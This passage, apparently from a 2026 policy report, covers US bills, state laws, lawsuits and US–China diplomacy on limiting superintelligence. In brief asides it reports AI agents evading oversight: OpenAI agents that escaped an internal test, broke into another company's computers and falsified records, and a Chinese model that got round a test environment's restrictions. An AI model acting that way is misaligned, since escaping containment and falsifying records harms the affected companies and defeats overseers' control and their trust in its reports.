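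The controls applied to finished models, which matters for superintelligence because Anthropic kept developing new models and released stronger ones in the autumn. The threat of losing a product might discourage a company from spending billions on it, but it might also encourage the company to keep its best model for internal research, which release rules don't cover. The federal rules that most clearly restrict development are the chip controls, which apply to China.

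### Trump's changing position

Trump's comments have changed more than his policy. On 14 September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference, and called the warnings about AI a hoax. Garekar reports that Trump said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." A week later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In October, however, he said AI needs watching so that it does not become too powerful, and after the November midterms he told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails.

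The October remark came before his party's defeat, so the defeat can't explain it, though the campaign might. Neither comment committed him to a law, and both are compatible with his view that a strong, smart president is enough of a guardrail. The government acted roughly in line with that view in June. Axios' *AI+ Government* described his approach that month as a "shadow AI policy" made through case-by-case interventions.

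### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law that limits frontier AI, though its members have proposed many. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes several bills about shutting down or tracking dangerous systems. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* covers an earlier attempt to limit AI hardware.

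| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Would it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium, March 2026 | Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Stop the building or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law | Yes, by limiting computing power |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft of June 2026 | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require outside audits of frontier developers and override some state laws | Possibly, if auditors' advice became binding |
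| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut down powerful systems, and let officials step in if one causes harm | Only in an emergency |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | Require a way for people to shut systems down in an emergency | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler (Republican), Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Create federal standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents | No |
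| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders, Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new agency has written rules | Yes |

The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill in September. Bill Gates has argued that mandatory monitoring would be more useful than kill switches, since AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. But OpenAI's agents got into another company's computers in July, and a shutdown system is easier to build before anyone needs it.

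#### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Six House members, three from each party, released the 269-page draft, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. It would require a frontier developer to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety plan and whether that plan was good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. The company could ignore the auditor's advice under the June draft, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would require it to do whatever the auditor considered necessary.

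This could become a real limit on development. If an auditor decided that no existing safety plan was adequate for the next training run, the company might have to wait until it had a better one. That is close to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for, but lawmakers would not have to define superintelligence in a statute. But a company would hire its own auditor, who might not want to lose a client by stopping its most important project.

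The bill's immediate problem was that House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterms. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

#### The bill to ban superintelligence

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill he and Casar unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before deploying it. Anyone who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

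Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach human level.

This threshold is much lower than outperforming people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because a system only has to equal people, and "a broad range" could mean a few dozen tasks. Public models already match skilled people at coding and optimization, so a prosecutor might argue that some of them are illegal. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. That provision would probably cover the OpenAI agents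 that falsified records in July.

A low bar lets the government act before superintelligence exists. But Casar says he doesn't want to pause all AI and hopes for medical breakthroughs, and a ban this broad could easily stop research he'd like to keep. The law also needs a clearer threshold than "broad range", because it can send an engineer to prison for 20 years.

The sponsors' best argument is that they are holding AI companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, points out that Meta and OpenAI both said last year that they would stop development if they could no longer make their systems safe. A company that means this loses little if the promise becomes law, at least if the law also binds its competitors.

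*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

Party leaders have been much vaguer. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said on 13 September that Congress must "act urgently" and called for slowing AI development. In a hostile account, *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI*, Benson (2026) complains that Jeffries named no bill. Two days later, Garekar found that congressional leaders agreed that something should be done but had no firm plans.

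### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January. They plan bills on independent testing, companies' liability for harm, and the electricity costs of data centres, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, named energy costs among his priorities. None of these plans would ban superintelligence.

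Trump can veto any AI bill, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everybody votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. They could instead attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass every year, such as the defence budget. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

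Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. But Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expect heavy spending on AI in 2027. Investors evidently did not expect new rules to stop the industry.

Congressional investigations may have an effect sooner than laws, because Trump can't veto them. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. Committees could also demand documents such as the White House's secret framework or the redacted parts of Anthropic's safety reports. Companies' internal records are probably the best evidence available to Congress of whether they are close to automating AI research.

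#### What voters want

Americans clearly favour some regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. In an October Reuters poll, most voters wanted new rules and thought Trump and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough. Even Trump says he doesn't mind guardrails. But the word is easy to agree with because it could mean anything from warning labels on chatbots to a ban on superintelligence.

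In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults directly about superhuman AI. The 64% figure discussed earlier combines people who would wait until developers had proved such AI safe and controllable with people who would never allow it. The poll is more than a year old and predates the July attack, which may have increased support for a ban.

Voters may care more about AI's more immediate effects. In a survey that Cappelletti describes, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Schumer's focus on electricity bills fits this concern. Limits on data centres could also slow frontier development, even if people voted for them only because of their bills.

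### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies most strictly to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model described at the beginning would slightly exceed the computing threshold.

These companies must publish a safety plan and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This requirement is unusual because it covers models that the public can't yet use.

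New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives a company only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan. Unlike an auditor under the Obernolte–Trahan bill, the Illinois auditor doesn't have to judge whether the plan is good enough.

None of the three laws limits development. A company may announce that it intends to build superintelligence, publish a plan for doing so and proceed. SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its plan, so a promise to stop at a certain level of danger would have some legal force. But the company can rewrite the plan, and vague promises carry less legal risk than strict ones. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic, with annual revenue of $65 billion.

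#### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has nevertheless tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. Supporters then failed to get similar language into the annual defence bill, so Trump turned to an executive order.

Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) describes a draft order that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and attached conditions to federal grants. Trump signed the final order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. But a president can't cancel a state law by himself, so he has to persuade a court or Congress to do it.

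The Obernolte–Trahan draft would give him part of what he wanted. For three years it would override state laws on the development of AI models, including limits on developing superintelligence, but still allow laws on deployment. There is a good case for a single national rule on superintelligence, since a company that faced a development ban in California could train its model in Texas. But if Congress passed the override without making the auditors' advice binding, no state could restrict development for three years, and there would still be no federal restriction.

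### California's suit against OpenAI

Officials from both parties have sued OpenAI. On 16 November California sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Florida's Republican attorney general had sued the company and Altman earlier in the year, accusing them of knowingly causing harm in a race for AI dominance.

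The California case is unusual because the agents escaped during an internal test, so it concerns how OpenAI develops its models as well as the products it sells. If the state wins, companies will have a strong financial reason to isolate their agents properly before giving them dangerous tasks. That would limit how they do research, but not how capable their models can become.

The suit will also test the argument that existing law is enough. California has to persuade a court that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI can reply that a joint attack by hundreds of agents was new, but that defence will be less convincing if another such attack happens. The state sued four months after the attack, and a final ruling could take years.

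### Antitrust and an agreed slowdown

Companies that want to slow down together also risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products could easily qualify, because customers would lose the benefit of competition. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that the ban protected public safety. People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

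On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks weak if it depends only on public statements, because companies may call for a new law together and each may decide on its own to slow down. But if several of them later paused at the same time, those statements could be used as evidence that they had agreed to pause.

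Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver covering talks about safety. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that a single company can legally slow down whenever it likes, but it would lose customers to its rivals.

Antitrust law probably allows some cooperation. Companies that share test results or methods for detecting deception aren't obviously restricting competition, while a joint cap on training compute would restrict it directly. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make a federal prosecution less likely, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing, and only Congress could fully protect the companies from those suits. Amodei's proposed compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would mostly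 avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

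## What the Chinese government and its advisers argue

Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public, which no American company has to do. But none of China's main AI rules stops a company from training a more capable model. So when Trump told *60 Minutes* that China had no restrictions like the ones his critics want, he was wrong about AI in general but close to right about superintelligence.

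Chinese statements about AI carry different weight depending on who makes them. Every ministry has to follow the line Xi Jinping sets in his speeches. Officials read *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, to learn how to interpret that line. A ministry's announcement shows what its staff are working on. Scholars and company founders speak for themselves, though some of them also advise the government.

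### Xi on human control

At the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke of a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", in the translation quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He had said nearly the same thing on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

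Xi's statement commits China to a principle, but not to any particular limit. He didn't say how anyone would recognise a system that was escaping control, or what its developer would then have to do. The principle would forbid superintelligence only if nobody could control it, so most American AI executives could agree to it. It may still help Chinese officials who want stricter testing, because they can now quote Xi and are less likely to be accused of holding back growth.

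Channing Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) asks whose control Xi means. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and much of the government worries more about the Party losing control of information than about people losing control of AI.

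Lee's best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk and put political security first. He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks to be set up soon. Lee summarises his remedies as stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, and they did not include slowing AI development.

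### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* published a much starker warning on 16 November, Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

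Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely to mean a burst of progress, but the passage's mention of a threat to human survival is hard to read as anything milder. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which suggests that the editors stood by it.

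The warning is a single sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing wants governments to draw safety red lines, but doesn't say where. Qing also recommends that they cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and move on to harder ones as trust grows. If progress is as fast as METR's measurements suggest, governments that follow this order may start cooperating on superintelligence too late.

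An essay in *Qiushi* doesn't bind companies, and some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. But the idea wasn't new to the government. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces it to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its drafters said they could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle of "preventing loss of control". The fear moved from a technical document to the Party's main theoretical journal in about two years, which suggests that the view is gaining support and is not just one author's eccentricity.

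### The promised law

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster AI legislation, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*, "China fits AI with a safety valve", 2026). Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, accidents and vulnerabilities themselves.

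A standard that covered the whole life cycle could apply during training, before any product exists. A limit on superintelligence would have to apply at that stage, but Wang did not announce that the standard would. Wang also promised transition periods, guidance to make compliance cheaper, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies in a given industry can experiment under looser rules. The legislation is meant both to regulate AI and to support the development of data, computing power and algorithms.

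Wang gave no date, and the November announcement was at least the fourth of its kind since July. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) described the intention in early July. At the end of that month, another official of the planning agency promised a faster AI law at a press conference and also praised new Chinese models with around a trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In August, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into legislation. The State Council, China's cabinet, had already put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no law followed. The November announcement therefore commits the agency to more work on a law but is weak evidence of what the law will contain or when it will arrive.

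### The rules already in force

Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, complains that Amodei's plan treats China as the difficult last member of a system that Western countries have yet to build, when China has been building one of its own in stages since 2022. These are its main parts:

| Rules | In force since | What they require | Do they limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
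| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator | No |
| "Deep synthesis" (AI-made images, sound, video and text) | January 2023 | Providers must check users' identities and label content that could mislead people | No |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration, and training data must come from lawful sources | Only indirectly |
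| Labelling | September 2025 | AI-made content needs a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data | No |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents | Not directly |

Officials had also written nearly 200 "key" technical standards by August, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

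The security assessment comes closest to a licence, and it shows that the regulator cares most about what models say. Under a standard first issued in February 2024, testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, many of which concern political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The test does not measure whether a model could break out of its developer's computers.

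The 2023 rules exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a far more capable model, keep it private and use it to automate AI research without needing an assessment. American release rules have the same gap.

The May guidelines go a little further. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A developer whose agents repeatedly escaped control would presumably have trouble complying. But the guidelines cover how agents should behave, and they don't cap training compute or require developers to stop development at some level of danger. China's standards also provide for outside evaluators, though developers may choose whether to commission one.

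A Chinese chatbot therefore needs something much like a license before its public launch, while Trump's June order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Neither country limits the development of superintelligence, so the lack of a Chinese limit doesn't show that China has an advantage.

Beijing could also do more than its written rules suggest. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The government could similarly order a laboratory to stop a training run without first passing a statute. This discretion makes foreigners nervous, because officials could give such an order and later withdraw it without announcing either decision.

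### Why Beijing resists a slowdown

When Amodei called for pacing in September, the Foreign Ministry in Beijing dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", Lee reports, and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for China. He told The News International that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

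Chinese officials often present the issue as a matter of fairness, arguing that poorer countries have a right to develop and that limits written now would lock them out. Qing cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI startups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Xi warned in Shanghai against "new historical injustice in AI".

This argument is good when applied to Kenya or Bolivia but much weaker when applied to China. ifeng cites research by MIT and Hugging Face which found that Chinese open models made up 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American models. A limit high enough to apply only to the few companies near superintelligence wouldn't stop a poor country from using any of these models. But it would stop Chinese companies from catching up with American ones, an objection that deserves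 an answer.

Suppose that an American company trains its best model with 10²⁷ operations and its Chinese rival uses 10²⁶. If an agreement allows both to double their training compute every year, the American company stays ten times ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. But if the agreement sets a fixed ceiling of 10²⁷ for everyone, the Chinese company can double its compute until it reaches the ceiling, after

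log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years

and then the two are level. So Beijing is right that some limits would freeze an American lead, but others would gradually erase it. American negotiators would presumably prefer the first kind. A Chinese official who rejects both has to rely on some other argument.

Export controls on chips make the suspicion worse. Without naming the United States, Qing blames "individual countries" for repeated rounds of controls that split the world's AI supply chain, and says this has eroded trust between the major powers. In Shanghai, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" immediately after calling for human control. A Chinese developer that can't buy the best chips would have to reach the ceiling in the example with worse hardware, so 3.3 years may be optimistic. Trump's executive order on "super intelligence" didn't reassure everyone either. The Foreign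 Ministry said that it "respects" the new name, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). But the commentator Mei (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"), thinks Washington is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition.

Beijing's economic plans give it another reason to keep developing AI. Under its "AI+" programme, the government wants AI in factories, laboratories, public services and homes. Its target is more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. Lee identifies the planning agency and the industry ministry as the main advocates of rapid development, with the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security favouring more control. But these economic plans are a poor reason to oppose a limit on superintelligence, because factories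 can install models that already exist, and it would take years to use them fully.

Some of the resistance comes from confidence in the state. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), first published in the New York Times, describes a belief that if an AI escaped, officials in Beijing could switch it off, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. China can cut off a network faster than most countries can, but the plan depends on officials noticing in time and on the AI being somewhere they can reach. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so there are copies on computers abroad that Chinese police cannot switch off. Publishing them is hard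 to reconcile with Xi's promise that AI will always remain under human control.

### Chinese arguments for restraint

Some of China's most senior computer scientists want firmer limits than their government has adopted. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in signing a list of red lines for AI. Yao, of Tsinghua University, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. One of the red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of equal or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.

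Taken literally, this red line would forbid fully automated AI research, which Amodei would only slow down. It wouldn't forbid superintelligence developed by human researchers, or an AI improving itself while a person approved each step without understanding it. Still, a laboratory can check whether a person approved a training run much more easily than whether a model is superintelligent. The signatories spoke for themselves, and Beijing has not made their red lines law.

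The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to turn similar ideas into a procedure. Its researchers propose that capability and safety should advance together, a principle they call the AI-45° Law, after the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. Their framework has "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines" that a system must not cross. It would pace development, because a developer whose model is too capable for its level of safety would have to wait. But nobody can measure safety as well as capability, so a laboratory could claim that the two were in balance at any level of capability.

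Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that AI developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Other companies later joined a Chinese pledge. Lee also mentions a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If so, outsiders can't judge the tests, and a company that found something alarming would face less pressure to act on it. Lee thinks developers worry more immediately about breaking content rules, because that could put them out of business.

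The scientists who favour restraint have less power than the ministries, but this may change. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compares AI safety with climate policy in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026). He argues that Chinese policymakers reached a turning point in the late 2000s and now genuinely believe climate change is dangerous. If they wanted only energy security, he says, they would not work so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. He concludes that AI safety, like climate policy, has to become a domestic priority in China and can't succeed as a foreign demand.

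The comparison with clean energy suggests that Beijing can change its mind, but perhaps not in the time available. Clean energy also gave Chinese manufacturers new products to sell, while a limit on superintelligence would not, except perhaps safety tools. Fear of disorder may be a stronger motive for a limit, since an AI that didn't obey its developer probably wouldn't obey the Party either.

### A global AI body

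The Chinese government's main diplomatic project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025 and launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi described it as a response to calls from the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres run with regional organisations such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

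These proposals are about sharing AI. Xi called for a worldwide governance framework "at an early date", but he didn't propose that WAICO inspect data centres, cap training compute or punish members. Qing wants each country to keep the right to choose how to govern AI, and opposes a single regulatory model. An organisation founded on that principle would struggle to ban superintelligence, because a ban works only if it is the same everywhere.

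American critics see the diplomacy as a bid for influence. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats it as a threat to the American position. The critics may be right about the motive, and Washington has made the bid easier by refusing to support new international structures. For superintelligence, the bigger problem is that WAICO has no power over the American companies closest to building it. It could perhaps persuade poorer countries not to host a covert project, but it can't replace a deal between Washington and Beijing.

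### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Trump presents Xi as a rival in a race to superintelligence. Chan and several other specialists think the Chinese government mainly wants useful applications of AI. The disagreement matters because the argument for racing depends on what China would do if the United States held back.

Trump's side can cite what Chinese laboratories say. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their goal is AGI. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seemed devoted to building it, according to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese researchers are also publishing more about what they call "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without human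 help. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier.

These statements show what the founders want, or at least what they tell investors, but they are weaker evidence of what Xi wants. Sheehan told Thompson that American observers interpret every new development as a sign that AGI is approaching, but that China's political leadership has not reached that conclusion. He says Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries. The "AI+" targets are for numbers of users and devices, while a government racing to superintelligence would more likely set targets for chips and training runs.

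Chinese scholars who advise a different course from America's also tend to doubt that superintelligence is a good investment. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst and thinks China's industry is more resilient. Jiang Yuhao, in an article summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), argues that heavy American spending has raised productivity mainly among software developers and data-centre operators. He adds that today's models can do only repetitive work that people can write down as explicit rules, but METR's measurements show that this claim is out of date. Both men's scepticism seems sincere, but it also suits China's interests because the country is short of chips.

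Chip shortages may affect how Chinese scientists imagine AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that they tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect a sudden leap in software. She suggests that each country expects AGI to come from the resources it already has. A laboratory following the Chinese route would need factories and years of trials, which would be easier for outsiders to see. But if the Americans are right, Chinese laboratories could change course quickly once they had the chips.

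The strongest evidence against a state-run race to superintelligence is that China lets its companies release their best models as free downloads. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to let a rival download the models leading up to it. But officials may stop these releases later, and a secret military programme would not appear in company announcements. The People's Liberation Army adopted "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, as a formal objective in 2019, and Lee finds few arguments for restraint in its public doctrine.

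On the public record, both accounts are partly right. The leading Chinese laboratories want AGI, and probably something beyond it, while the government puts most of its effort into adoption and political control. Trump describes the ambitions of some Chinese founders as if they were Xi's policy. Chan's reading fits the government's behaviour better, but the government could start racing once it saw what the winner would gain.

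Chorzempa says the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to alignment and security. If so, an American slowdown would also slow them to some extent, because they would have less to copy. This weakens the claim that China would race ahead alone, but it also means that Chinese companies are relying on American ones for a solution to alignment that doesn't exist yet.

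## What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no agreement that limits the development of AI. Their leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to tell each other about AI incidents. They may have made a broader military promise in November, but only the American side has described it.

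### The nuclear understanding of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments made this public afterwards. Officials from the two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva that May but issued no joint statement.

The promise was easy to make, because neither leader wanted to hand a launch decision to a computer. It addresses one danger of a race, which is that a government afraid of losing might automate its nuclear forces. But it still allows both countries to use AI to watch for incoming missiles, recommend targets and estimate how long a president has to respond. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI's warning would still make the decision, but might have less control over it than most people would hope. Neither country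 can check whether the other is complying, because the software would be inside the other's most secret military systems.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the first of their three meetings so far this year. In September, their officials held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

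*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side at those talks proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the United States, said officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) ("China and the US to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen"). Adding AI to the trade talks let the two sides use an existing regular meeting, but it also put economic officials in charge of a subject that requires knowledge of model testing and military crises.

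The UN Security Council held its session on AI on 23 September, the day Xi's state visit to the United States began. At the session, Kratsios objected to new international structures, and Delangue complained about the safeguards in American models. Delangue was in effect asking governments to make sure defenders can use capable models, not to slow development. The Council couldn't have imposed a slowdown on either country, because both have a veto.

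### What the September texts contain

The White House published its account of the visit late on 25 September. China published its list of eight "deliverables and understandings" a day later, and AI was the seventh item. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list.

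| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Shared name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

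The two governments clearly agreed on the talks and the channel, but it is more doubtful that they agreed on a shared name. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The Foreign Ministry later said that it "respects" Trump's term, which doesn't mean the ministry has adopted it. When the leaders met again in November, an article by China's state news agency reported Xi talking about AI and Trump talking about "super intelligence".

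The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two countries' militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an accident looked like a military attack, although it isn't specifically about AI.

Within days, officials on both sides played down what the dialogue committed them to. Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said China was willing to keep talking but regarded the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So the Chinese government wants the global governance that the White House is trying to prevent, and the dialogue can continue only while the two governments avoid the question.

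### What happened in November

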